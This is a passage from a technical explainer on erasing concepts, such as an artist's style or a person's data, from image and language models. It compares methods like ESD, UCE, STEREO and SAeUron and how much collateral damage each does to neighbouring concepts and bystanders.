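where η (eta) sets the strength. The loss, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes it out, is the squared distance between this target and the new copy's prediction. Suppose that for one number in the picture the original predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with the painter's name. Her name contributes 0.2. With η at 1 the target is 0.3, and with η at 3 it is −0.1.

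ESD harms other painters because it subtracts the whole 0.2. That 0.2 includes her red boat and low horizon, but also the wet paper, soft edges and harbours that the model learned from thousands of people. ESD's loss contains no term for anybody else's pictures, so damage to them doesn't affect training. *CRCE* (2025) also criticises ESD for removing its target without accounting for related concepts.

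How far the damage spreads depends on which weights the provider trains. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt contains the name. ESD-u changes the other layers, which help to draw a thing whether or not the prompt mentions it. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh with ESD-u, pictures generated in other artists' styles also lost aspects of his style. ESD-x caused little of this damage. They recommend ESD-x for removing artists and ESD-u for removing nudity, which has to disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

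ESD-x does less harm to the painter's colleagues, but it is more likely to leave her style available, since a user can describe it without naming her. It can also affect people whose prompts share words with her name. If she were called Marina Brook, the edit would change how the model processes "marina" in her name, which could affect someone who asks for a picture of a marina at dusk.

Raising η doesn't solve this. In tests on nudity, higher values removed more nudity but also made ordinary objects harder to recognise. Some removals were incomplete anyway. ESD removed the crosses from churches and the ribs from parachutes, but not the churches or parachutes themselves.

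Gandikota and colleagues also describe a variant of ESD for erasing a single work of art. This variant is the one to try first when a provider's legal duty covers one memorised painting.

### An artist and a genre at a small angle

A model represents a concept internally as a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to show why a removal does damage.

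Let the painter be an arrow of length 1 along the horizontal axis, a = (1, 0). Let loose watercolour be another arrow of length 1, at an angle of 20 degrees to the first, g = (0.94, 0.34). The first number in g, 0.94, is the part of the genre's arrow that lies in the painter's direction.

Now remove the painter by deleting everything in her direction, which mathematicians call projecting it out:

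g − 0.94 × a = (0.94, 0.34) − (0.94, 0) = (0, 0.34)

The painter's arrow shrinks to zero. The genre's arrow shrinks to 34 per cent of its original length, although nobody asked to remove the genre.

| Angle between artist and genre | Length the genre keeps | Length it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 83% |
| 20° | 0.34 | 66% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 29% |
| 60° | 0.87 | 13% |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0% |

A gentler edit could delete only half of the component in the painter's direction. At 20 degrees, the genre would then become (0.47, 0.34), with a length of 0.58. It would still lose 42 per cent of its length, and half of the painter would remain.

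In a real model, deleting a direction can do less damage to neighbouring concepts, because the many dimensions leave more room for concepts to differ. The effects are also harder to predict, because each layer changes the arrows that represent concepts before passing them on. But a provider that deletes a direction always deletes it for every concept that uses it.

### Rewriting the link between words and pictures

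ESD adjusts the weights in a thousand small steps, whereas UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new weights in a single step that takes less than a minute. UCE changes only the cross-attention layers. In these layers, two tables of weights turn each word's embedding into a "key", which helps determine where in the picture the word applies, and a "value", which contains information about what to draw there.

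Let W be one of these tables, and c the embedding of a word, so that W × c is the word's output. The provider makes two lists, one of concepts to erase and one of concepts to protect. For each erased concept it picks a replacement output v. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, give the example of Kelly McKernan, one of the artists suing Stability AI, whose name they redirect to plain "art". UCE then looks for the new table that makes this sum as small as possible:

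(sum over erased concepts of |W_new × c − v|²) + (sum over protected concepts of |W_new × c − W_old × c|²)

The first part is small when the erased names produce their replacements, and the second is small when the protected names still produce what they did before. Both parts are squares, so a standard formula gives the best table directly.

An edit affects neighbours because the model uses the same table for every word. Changing the output for "Kelly McKernan" also changes the output for any embedding that points partly the same way. TIME, an earlier method that UCE builds on, had only a general penalty for changing the table too much. Gandikota and colleagues note that a TIME edit that makes the model draw doctors as women might also make it draw teachers as women. UCE lets the provider list concepts to protect, such as teachers.

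Being on the list helps a concept a great deal, but a short list can make things worse for concepts left off it. In the earlier example, the painter and the watercolour genre are 20 degrees apart. If the old table leaves every arrow unchanged, UCE can, in two dimensions, send the painter to zero and preserve the genre perfectly. Pen-and-wash drawing, which is not on the list, is 20 degrees from the painter on the other side, at (0.94, −0.34). This arrow equals 1.88 × a − g. The edit reduces the painter's part to zero and leaves the genre's part unchanged, so pen-and-wash becomes −g, the exact opposite of watercolour. Plain projection, which does not protect the genre, would have shrunk pen-and-wash by two thirds instead.

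With hundreds of dimensions and a long list, the effect on those left off can be much milder. Gandikota and colleagues found that protecting some artists also reduced the damage to artists on neither list. But once they removed more than 500 artists, the model got worse at pictures in general, even with protection. They suggest that it needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later method, EMCID, which combines a calculation like UCE's with some training and can make more than 1,000 edits at once.

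### Hardening a removal against indirect prompts

After an ordinary edit to remove the concept of a horse, an attacker can search for an embedding that brings it back. The embedding works like an invented word that makes the edited model draw a horse.

STEREO, the method that ruined the donkeys in the first section's example, uses such attacks to prepare its defence. It works in two stages. In the first, it removes the horse, searches for an invented word that restores it, removes that too, and repeats. In the second, it goes back to the original weights and performs a single removal against everything it has found. It also pulls the model towards an "anchor", a prompt for something harmless that should survive. In simplified form, and in the notation used for ESD, the target is

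N(x) + α × [N(x, anchor) − N(x)] − η × (average of N(x, p) − N(x) over all the prompts p that it found)

ESD subtracts the contribution of one name, while STEREO subtracts the contributions of a whole collection, including invented words that needn't correspond to anything a person would call a horse. One of these words may produce a horse by combining four legs, a long muzzle and a field, all of which the model also needs to draw a donkey. Each word added to the collection blocks another way of generating a horse, but also suppresses more of the features that horses share with other animals.

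Consistent with that, *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstood an attack known as CCE that defeated other hardened methods, but its image quality suffered. *SuMa*'s own method moves the whole group of directions that represents the target onto a nearby group, so that a garbage truck comes out as a semi-trailer truck. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces S-GRACE, which uses only one adversarial example at a time and finishes in four minutes, but the paper reports that S-GRACE is still vulnerable to CCE.

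Other hardened methods add a term to protect what remains. *Receler* (2023) trains a small add-on against attack prompts and penalises it for changing visual features unrelated to the target. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) explains that AdvUnlearn penalises differences between the old and new models on a list of concepts to retain. These terms reduce the damage, but Wang and colleagues' minimum still applies to any method that must withstand indirect prompts.

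### Switching off features while the model runs

SAeUron changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, and leaves the weights as they are. At one layer of Stable Diffusion, the activations form a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,280 numbers at each. A second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each set of 1,280 numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a brick pattern or a butterfly.

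To choose which features to switch off, Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, give each one a score:

score = (its share of all feature activity in pictures of the target) − (its share in other pictures)

They then insert the autoencoder between two parts of the model. Whenever a chosen feature is more active than average, the software multiplies it by a negative number, which reverses its effect, and passes the result to the next part. On average, fewer than two features were enough to identify an object. A provider can also look at where in a picture a feature is active before deciding to block it, which would not be possible by inspecting changed weights.

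When a provider switches off a feature, it harms any neighbour that relies on that feature, and this may not be clear from the score. Suppose a feature for paint bleeding into wet paper makes up 5 per cent of the activity in the painter's pictures and in all other watercolours, and none elsewhere. If only 20 of 1,000 comparison pictures are watercolours, the feature's average share across the comparison set is 0.1 per cent. It then scores 4.9 points out of a possible 5, almost the same as a feature found only in the painter's work. The provider can correct for this by filling the comparison set with other watercolours.

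*SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that SAeUron's autoencoder learns without labels and may spread one concept over several features, which makes removal harder. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that results depend heavily on the autoencoder's quality and are less accurate for concepts missing from its training data. The method also slows image generation by about 10 per cent. A larger drawback for the requester is that the original weights still contain everything the method is meant to remove, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the autoencoder.

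### Forgetting text in a language model

In ordinary training, a chatbot's loss is high when the model gave a passage's actual words a low probability, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training on a passage subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the model's weights, which makes the passage more likely. Gradient ascent, the simplest way to make a model forget a passage, adds it instead, which makes the passage less likely.

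Suppose the blogger wrote, "I started lithium in March, after the worst winter of my life." Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "lithium" after her name, as it should. It also lowers the probability of "in", "after" and "of my life" in sentences about illness, where other people need them. The probability taken from "lithium" shifts to other words, and if those are the names of other drugs, the chatbot may start telling people that she took the wrong one.

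Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The loss is a logarithm, so cutting a probability from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the loss by the same amount as cutting it from 0.0005 to 0.00025. The program keeps lowering the probability of the blog's text long after the model has stopped repeating it, and if nobody stops the program, the model can no longer write coherent text.

Negative preference optimisation, introduced in 2024, puts a floor under this. It compares the passage's current probability with its probability in the original model. If R is the first divided by the second, the loss is

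(2/β) × log(1 + R^β)

which can't fall below zero. In effect, the program takes the same steps as gradient ascent but multiplies each one by 2R^β / (1 + R^β). At the start R is 1 and so is the multiplier. Suppose the passage has 100 tokens and each has become half as likely. R is then 2 to the power of −100. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.002, and the forgetting has almost stopped.

This limits how far the model moves, but the early steps still go in the same direction as before and hit the same shared words. To protect those, developers add a "retain" set, a collection of text on which the model should stay as it was:

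total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss rises when the model gets worse at predicting the retained text, or when its predictions drift from the original model's. A larger λ (lambda) better preserves the model's behaviour on the retained text, but the model forgets less of the material targeted for removal.

The choice of text for the retain set matters at least as much as λ. A set of general encyclopaedia articles would barely register damage to conversations about depression. For the blogger, the provider should include other people's accounts of the illness and pages about other women with her name. It must exclude copies of her own posts, or the retain set will train the model on the material the rest of the procedure is meant to remove.

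### Methods designed to protect neighbours

In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, researchers try to build this protection into the removal method. They have to decide which concepts count as neighbours, and their answers vary a lot.

#### Putting the neighbours back

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* presents NLCE, which finds neighbours automatically. It searches a large pool, such as the titles of Wikipedia articles, for terms with embeddings close to the target's. It drops abstract terms and those whose articles few people read, and ranks the rest by visual similarity. It then applies this operation to the cross-attention layers:

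P = 1 − β × A + γ × G × A

Here A picks out the target's directions, G picks out the neighbours' directions, and β and γ set the strength of each part. The middle term removes the target, and the last term restores the portion of what was removed that neighbours use.

In the two-dimensional example, with β and γ both at 1, the watercolour genre's arrow first falls to (0, 0.34) and then gets back 0.88 of its original value. It ends at (0.83, 0.64), with a length of 1.05 and a direction 18 degrees from the original. That is a large improvement for other watercolourists. But the same operation turns the painter's arrow into 0.94 × g, which restores 88 per cent of her direction because the genre's arrow points almost the same way as hers.

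NLCE has two further stages to catch such remnants. It finds the areas of the picture where the model's attention to the target remains, weakens that attention, and then sets the activations there to zero. This suits an object that occupies part of the picture, such as a dog on a lawn. But a style covers the whole picture, so confining the edit to certain areas does little for a watercolourist. In some tests the target also remained partly recognisable.

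The search for neighbours has gaps that matter to bystanders. It won't find a little-known painter without a Wikipedia article, and its filter against abstract terms could discard the name of a genre.

#### Describing the target more fully

A provider can also protect neighbours by defining more precisely what it removes. TICoE, the method in *Beyond Text Prompts*, has a language model write many descriptions of the concept being removed, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church" for a church. It takes random weighted averages of their embeddings, so each blend stays within the range of the descriptions. It also adds reference pictures at three scales, so that the model can learn both fine detail and overall layout, and then trains against a target like ESD's.

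The blends cover indirect wordings that a single name would miss, and the pictures should help separate a gun from a camera held in the same pose. But the results depend heavily on the descriptions. One description for the church is "church tower", and a town hall may also have a tower.

#### Cutting words out of the prompt

Han, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, argue that removing Van Gogh from a model's weights tends to damage "impressionism" and "brushstroke" as well, because the concepts overlap. GrOCE therefore edits the prompt instead. It builds a graph that links words with similar embeddings, spreads a score from the target along these links for up to two steps, and selects the eight highest-scoring words. Before the prompt reaches the image model, GrOCE deletes any word in it that overlaps too strongly with this group.

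GrOCE leaves the weights unchanged, so unrelated words are safe. Close neighbours may do worse than under the other methods. In Han and colleagues' illustration, the group around "bear" includes "panda", so a user who wants a panda could lose the word. They count this as thorough removal of a bear, and it might be for a dangerous concept, but for an artist's name it would mean deliberately deleting the genre. Like a filter, GrOCE also has no effect on a downloaded model that someone runs without it.

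#### Keeping the edit out of protected directions

UCE adds up the harm to the target and the harm to protected concepts, so it can trade one against the other. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent that trade-off. It first collects the embeddings of the concepts to protect and finds the directions that those concepts hardly use. It then restricts the edit to those directions. The preparation takes about three hours, after which each removal takes five seconds.

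HOSE is called "hierarchical" because it sets different limits on how much each layer can change. Early layers handle textures and edges used in almost every picture, and their errors carry through all the later layers, so HOSE allows very little change there. It allows more in deeper layers, which hold more specific concepts.

The protection is only partial. For nudity and violence, a direction in the deeper layers counts as unused if its weight is up to a fifth of the strongest direction's, so the edit can still change directions that protected concepts rely on. The protected concepts in those tests also came from a random sample of everyday captioned photographs, which helps protect pictures in general but is poorly suited to protecting a target's closest neighbours.

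Wei and colleagues report several cases where HOSE failed. It only partly removed the cassette player, because the model's representation of one overlaps with that of electronic devices in general. Removing the tench, a freshwater fish, made cassette players and churches harder to detect, perhaps because the edit also suppressed repetitive textures. One type of attack brought back violence, which has no fixed appearance to remove. Another brought back nudity, because HOSE had spared the early layers to protect other concepts, and those layers kept enough texture to rebuild it.

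#### Choosing what replaces the target

Many methods remove a target concept by redirecting it to another concept, called an anchor, as UCE redirects an artist to "art". In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the target left too much of it in place, while anchors far from the target removed it well but did the most damage. In general, close neighbours of the target were harmed much more than unrelated concepts.

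They got the best balance from siblings, which are concepts in the same category as the target that can't also be the target. SELECT uses a language model to generate candidates, discards those that call up the same associations as the target, and ranks higher those that read naturally in the target's place. The best candidate becomes the anchor, and the next best go on the list of concepts to protect. For nudity, one anchor was "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves".

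The anchor needs to be chosen carefully when the request concerns an artist. The painter's nearest sibling might be another living watercolourist. If the provider used him as the anchor, anyone who typed her name would get an imitation of his work, and he would have reason to request removal too.

Zhang and colleagues also traced which layers each removal depends on. Removing celebrities depended mostly on a few cross-attention layers, while the effect for artists' styles and objects was spread across more layers. Concepts with a more spread-out effect were harder to remove reliably and more sensitive to the choice of anchor. A provider may therefore find it easier to remove a famous face than a style.

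SELECT treats each target separately, so its choices can conflict when related requests arrive together. If twelve watercolourists ask to be removed, the best anchor for one may be another of the twelve, and the protected list for a third may include both. In their tests on 200 celebrities and 200 artists' styles, Zhang and colleagues avoided these conflicts by protecting a fixed list of 100 names instead of each target's own neighbours. They suspect that this left some of those neighbours exposed to damage.

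## Measuring the harm to others and checking that the removal worked

Suppose the provider has used one of these methods to edit the painter's name out of its image model. It then has to check whether other prompts can still produce her harbours and whether other people's watercolours have got worse. It needs both checks because it could pass the first by making the model return a grey square for every prompt, and the second by leaving the model unedited.

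### Four sets of prompts

Wang and colleagues tested each removal with four sets of prompts, which the table adapts to the painter.

| Prompts | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A harbour, with her name | Removal: the share of pictures that no longer show the target |
| Indirect | Loose washes, a low horizon and one red boat, without her name | Indirect recovery: the share of pictures that still show the target |
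| Neighbour | A harbour by another watercolourist | Neighbour preservation: the edited model's accuracy divided by the original's |
| Control | A cactus or a police car | Control preservation: the same calculation for unrelated things |

The target depends on what her claim covers. If it covers only *Harbour at Low Tide*, the tester should count recognisable copies of that painting and treat new pictures of harbours in her style as neighbours.

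Wang and colleagues wrote the indirect prompts using words that often appear near the target's name in picture captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for a horse, but left out the name itself. They generated 100 pictures from direct prompts, between 100 and 235 from indirect ones, and 50 for each neighbour and control. Both models started from the same random noise, so any difference between a pair of pictures comes from the edit. They then used CLIP, a program that scores how well a picture matches a caption, to pick the best label for each picture from a list of 65.

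If the original model drew a recognisable donkey in 40 of 50 pictures and the edited model does so in 30, the edited model has preserved 75 per cent of the original's successes. The comparison with the original matters just as much for indirect prompts. The unedited model drew a castle for only 9.5 per cent of the indirect castle prompts, so the fall to 6.5 per cent after ESD was a small improvement. SEOT, a method that changes the prompt's embedding but not the model's weights, stopped 68 per cent of direct prompts from producing a dog, but indirect prompts produced one 30 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent before the removal.

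If none of 100 pictures shows the target, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, or 30,000 pictures in every million from similar prompts. With 50 pictures per neighbour, a fall in accuracy from 85 to 75 per cent could easily be chance. An average neighbour preservation of 80 per cent could mean that the model lost a fifth of its accuracy on each of five painters, or that it lost all of its accuracy on one and none on the others, so the provider should report every neighbour separately.

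### Which concepts count as neighbours

A provider that picked neighbours by intuition would probably miss some. Wang and colleagues chose ten plausible candidates for each target and three unrelated controls, and recorded the model's activations for 50 prompts about each. They kept a candidate if the distance between its average position and the target's was among the shortest quarter of all the distances in that pool. People still have to list the candidates, so the method can't identify a painter whom nobody thought to include.

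A bigger problem with the lists this produced is that the neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. Anyone who wants dogs removed presumably wants labradors removed too. When STEREO, the hardened method, removed nearly all of dog's neighbours, at least some of that removal was therefore intended.

Other researchers expect narrower concepts to disappear along with the broader one. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, treat "kitten" and "tabby" as other words for a cat, and count tigers and cheetahs as the neighbours to protect. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, expect a model that has lost "vehicle" to lose "car" too. They found that cars and other members of a removed category still appeared in more than 80 per cent of cases across six categories.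 After "dog" is removed, one benchmark can therefore count the loss of labradors as damage, while another counts their survival as a failed removal.

The horse's overlap depends heavily on which list is used. Mares account for most of it, while donkeys share 41 per cent of the horse's region inside the model and zebras share 30 per cent. The total for animals other than horses is between 41 and 81 per cent. The cat is a cleaner test because four of its five neighbours are wild species (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah). STEREO preserved only 27.6 per cent of the cat's neighbours, so the removal does harm neighbouring concepts, even if the figures for dogs exaggerate the harm.

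Before the edit, the provider should list which names to remove, which to preserve and which are unrelated. For the painter, misspellings of her name belong on the removal list and her colleagues' names on the list to preserve. If the provider waits until after the edit, it can count a related name that the edit badly damaged as one it meant to remove.

### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to remove the concepts dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4. No method averaged both above 90 on removal and above 80 on preserving neighbouring concepts across the five.

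| Method | Removal | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

TRUST, which retrains only the parts of the network most associated with the target, comes closest to both removing the target and preserving its neighbours. STEREO scores 5.6 points higher than TRUST on removal but 58.4 points lower on preserving neighbours. STEREO also blocks more indirect prompts than most methods, with only 3.5 per cent still bringing back the target. But SLD, which steers each picture away from the target while the model generates it, let through just 0.5 per cent and preserved 58.8 per cent of neighbours, so STEREO evidently did far more damage than removal required. However, a provider that publishes its weights can't rely on SLD.

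The target matters as much as the method. The castle overlaps least with its neighbours and the dog most.

| Method | Castle: removal | Castle: neighbours preserved | Dog: removal | Dog: neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEOT | 98.0 | 98.2 | 68.0 | 84.2 |
| ESD | 88.0 | 83.0 | 75.0 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0 | 83.1 | 96.0 | 63.1 |
| STEREO | 100.0 | 32.0 | 100.0 | 1.8 |

SEOT and AdvUnlearn both scored above 90 on removal and above 80 on preservation for the castle, so the general finding holds for averages but not for every target. The only other exception came when Wang and colleagues tried four methods on five extra targets. ESD scored 97.9 on removing the snake and preserved 81.3 per cent of its neighbours. This result is rather odd, because those neighbours were themselves snakes, including cobras and pythons.

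A method's average is also a poor guide to a particular request. SAeUron, which switches off selected features while the model runs, preserved 82.5 per cent of the horse's neighbours but only 4.3 per cent of the dog's.

Removal may harm neighbouring concepts more in newer models. ESD removed the dog about equally well from Stable Diffusion 1.4, its successor SDXL and the more recent FLUX, with removal scores between 75 and 78. But it preserved 93.5 per cent of the dog's neighbours in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 77.1 per cent in SDXL and 35.6 per cent in FLUX. The models produce different kinds of pictures, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is large. The overlap also differs between models. The castle's was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, so a provider has to measure the overlap in its own model.

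Twelve of the thirteen methods preserved more than 85 per cent of the controls, which suggests that damage stays close to the target. Saha and colleagues found more widespread damage. They tested six methods with 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". Accuracy on everything that was supposed to stay fell from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent, with the largest losses closest to the target. Their prompts are more detailed than "a police car", which may explain much of the difference.

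Saha and colleagues also found that removing a concept can put colours and other attributes on the wrong objects. When they removed "couch" and asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant came out blue. Such errors increased by 17 to 26 per cent after removal. The neighbour score would not change, because CLIP would still label the picture "potted plant".

### What the mathematical bound proves

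Wang and colleagues also argue that some damage is unavoidable whatever the method. They start from the region that a concept's activations occupy inside the model and define the entanglement coefficient κ (kappa) as

κ = (size of the part of the target's region that other concepts share) / (size of the target's whole region)

The overlap figures given earlier for the horse, dog and castle are estimates of κ from sample prompts. The bound is

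γ ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε (epsilon) | The highest probability, for any prompt, that the edited model still shows the target |
| L | The most that the probability of showing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit |
| γ (gamma) | The limit that the provider wants to set on how far, on average, the edit moves the activations for everything other than the target |

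For the horse, κ is 0.81. Wang and colleagues estimated L at 0.174, so moving the activations by one unit changes the probability of a horse by at most 17.4 percentage points. Suppose the provider wants ε to be 0.05. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A prompt that always produced a horse may now produce one at most 5 per cent of the time. Its probability has to fall by 0.95, so its activations must move by at least 0.95 / 0.174, or about 5.5 units.
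2. Other concepts share 81 per cent of the horse's region, and their activations there have to move as well.
3. On average, the activations for other concepts therefore move by at least 0.81 × 5.5, or about 4.4 units.

The same calculation gives about 1.5 units for the castle. Whenever κ is above zero, a removal that never fails (ε = 0) must also change something other than its target.

The move from step 2 to step 3 is a problem because κ measures a share of the target's region, while the harm to other people depends on the proportion of their prompts that fall in the shared part. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues assume that this proportion is at least κ, which they say holds if prompts are spread roughly evenly over each concept's region. But an even spread would make the proportion depend on the size of the other concepts' regions, which κ does not account for.

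Consider one painter in a large genre. Suppose her region lies entirely inside watercolour's, which is a hundred times larger.

| Removal | κ | Prompts that fall in the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| The painter, with watercolour as the neighbour | 1.00 | 1% of watercolour prompts |
| Watercolour, with the painter as the neighbour | 0.01 | 100% of the painter's prompts |

If the provider removes the painter, watercolour prompts must move by 5.5 units on average under the bound, but the argument supports only a hundredth of that. If the provider removes watercolour, the bound requires almost no movement in the painter's prompts, even though every picture in the painter's style falls inside the region being removed. κ therefore overstates the harm to a large genre and understates the harm to a single artist within it.

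Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that overlap can be this lopsided. When they compared ten concepts in SDXL, κ was 0.72 for "horse" and zero for "pony". They set a separate distance threshold for each concept, which may explain part of the gap.

Their figures for STEREO also cast doubt on the bound. Removing horses moved the activations for castles and cars by 2.1 units, and those for ponies, donkeys and deer by 6.9 units more. Horses still appeared for 7.5 per cent of indirect prompts. If that is ε, the bound requires an average movement of about 4.3 units across everything else the model can draw. Most things have no more in common with a horse than a castle does, so the real average is probably much nearer 2. The bound could still hold if L is larger than they measured, or if some untested prompt produces horses more than half the time, but it seems more likely that the added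 assumption is wrong.

Even a sound bound on how far activations move wouldn't prove that pictures get worse. L sets a maximum on how much a picture can change when its activations move, but no minimum. The activations for a picture of a donkey could shift by 4 units and the picture could still be good.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. STEREO preserved fewer neighbours at each step up in κ, from 32.0 per cent for the castle to 1.8 per cent for the dog. For the five extra targets, the average share preserved across four methods fell less, from 65.0 per cent at the lowest κ to 58.8 per cent at the highest. κ is therefore a useful warning before an edit, at least when the target and its neighbours are of similar size. A provider shouldn't tell a court that damage to a particular painter is mathematically inevitable. It can use the same recorded activations to estimate the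 share of that painter's region that overlaps with the target's, which is more relevant.

### Artists' styles

Wang and colleagues did not test artists' styles. Amara and colleagues removed 15 artists one at a time and asked for pictures in the style of similar artists, such as Cézanne after removing Van Gogh. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the artist named in the prompt.

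| Method | Removed artist, by name | Removed artist, paraphrased | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 72.3 | 80.7 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 21.1 | 52.2 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 20.2 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| ESD | 15.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5 | 37.4 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

ESD failed to remove the artist reliably and also harmed similar artists. CLIP still recognised the removed artist in 61.9 per cent of pictures from paraphrased prompts, but similar artists in only 40.3 per cent. Receler did the most damage, even though its training penalises changes to unrelated visual features. That penalty presumably did little to protect features that two artists share.

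In the same benchmark, accuracy fell further for similar artists than for similar objects, where it dropped from 85.0 per cent to between 64.3 and 82.7. The most damaging method kept about three quarters of the original accuracy for objects and a third for artists. CLIP is less reliable at telling artists apart, scoring 69.0 per cent even for the unedited model, so small differences in the table mean little. Amara and colleagues left each method's protection list at its default, and a provider that listed the similar artists would probably get better results.

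Some newer methods seem to do much less harm. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures the change with FID, which compares two sets of pictures as groups and is zero if they match. After a method called CARE removed Van Gogh, the FID was 2.44 for Monet, 4.80 for Caravaggio, 5.86 for Picasso and 8.59 for Andy Warhol. Negative prompting, which tells the model what to avoid, produced several scores above 90 when it removed Picasso. Monet is arguably the closest of the four to Van Gogh, yet his pictures changed least. They also changed least when CARE removed Picasso, so the reason may have more to do with Monet's pictures than with how close his style is to the removed artist's. All these artists are famous and the model has seen their work many times, so the harm may be greater for a living watercolourist with forty pictures online.

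Removals also differ in which other concepts they damage. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) removed more than 70 styles and more than 70 objects, and measured how pictures of 24 other concepts changed after each removal. Eight of these concepts were close to the removed one, eight were at a middle distance and eight were far away. If distance made no difference, each group would account for a third of the total change.

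| Removed concept | Share of the change in near concepts | Share in far concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 39.4% | 29.4% |
| Artist's style | 34.5% | 32.5% |

For styles, distance made very little difference. Amara and colleagues looked only at similar artists, so their results don't contradict this. Zhang, Zhang and Liu counted every change in a picture, including harmless ones, and the gap between styles and objects is modest. Still, a provider that tests only prompts for the artists closest to the painter could miss half or more of what it has changed. It should add prompts for oil portraits, photographs and other things that seem unrelated to her.

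A long list of other styles creates the opposite risk, that an average will hide severe damage to a few of them. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a dataset for testing the removal of styles, measures accuracy on every other style and, separately, on objects. Suppose a collection has 50 other styles and the edit leaves the model unable to produce the two that most resemble the painter's. Average accuracy across the 50 styles would fall by only about 4 per cent.

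### Faces, namesakes and groups of people

The best test of faces so far comes from *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026), which uses 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. The researchers removed eight people in turn and used face-comparison software to check the effect on related people, such as Joe Biden after Barack Obama was removed. Their method weakens features associated with the target, but only as much as each prompt activates them. They report that, of the seven methods they tried, theirs best balanced removing the target with preserving related people. They intend it for providers that run the model themselves.

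Biden counts as a neighbour largely because he shares a profession and a setting with Obama. No prompt in this test would detect harm to a private woman who looks like the requester, because the model doesn't link her name to her face. A provider could come closer to detecting such harm by generating many faces from descriptions of age, build and hair, before and after the edit, and checking whether one kind of face has become rare or distorted.

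There is little evidence on whether removal harms some groups more than others. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks measure forgetting and general usefulness, but not whether a model starts to confuse the removed group with related groups that should stay. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that tested five removal methods, warns that removal may amplify gender and ethnic biases. Testers who rely on face recognition may also overlook damage to the people it recognises worst, because it makes more errors for some combinations of gender and skin tone than for others.

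In language models, the bystanders include people who share a name with the person whose data is removed and people who ask about related subjects. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that unlearning can destroy harmless knowledge without lowering standard test scores much, so a good score is weak evidence that this knowledge survived. They generated questions to find such losses. In the worst case, the edited model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7 per cent of these questions, although the original model could answer them. Ordinary users would see a much lower failure rate, because the questions were designed to expose failures.

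Much of the research on making models forget people uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on the full set and then had it forget some of the invented authors. They tested what it still knew with questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general. Those questions aren't designed to detect harm to someone who shares a forgotten author's name. For the blogger, the provider would have to write its own questions about other women with her name, about depression, and about lithium and similar drugs.

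### Damage that builds up over many requests

Nearly all these experiments remove one thing from a fresh copy of the model. A real provider would receive requests every week and edit a model that it had already edited many times.

The provider has to compare each new version of the model with the model as it was before the first removal, because small losses accumulate. If each removal lowers the quality of the model's watercolours by 2 per cent, then after 50 removals 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, of the original quality is left. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one records fifty losses of 2 per cent, each of which looks acceptable. Real losses won't compound so regularly.

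There is little direct evidence of how fast damage accumulates over successive removals. Gandikota and colleagues saw a general decline with UCE, but they removed hundreds of artists in a single calculation. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) presents a method that removes several styles one after another. Its sample pictures of frogs, waterfalls and flowers change little as the styles are removed. But subjects such as frogs are far from an artist's style, and a selection of pictures can't reveal a slow decline of a few per cent.

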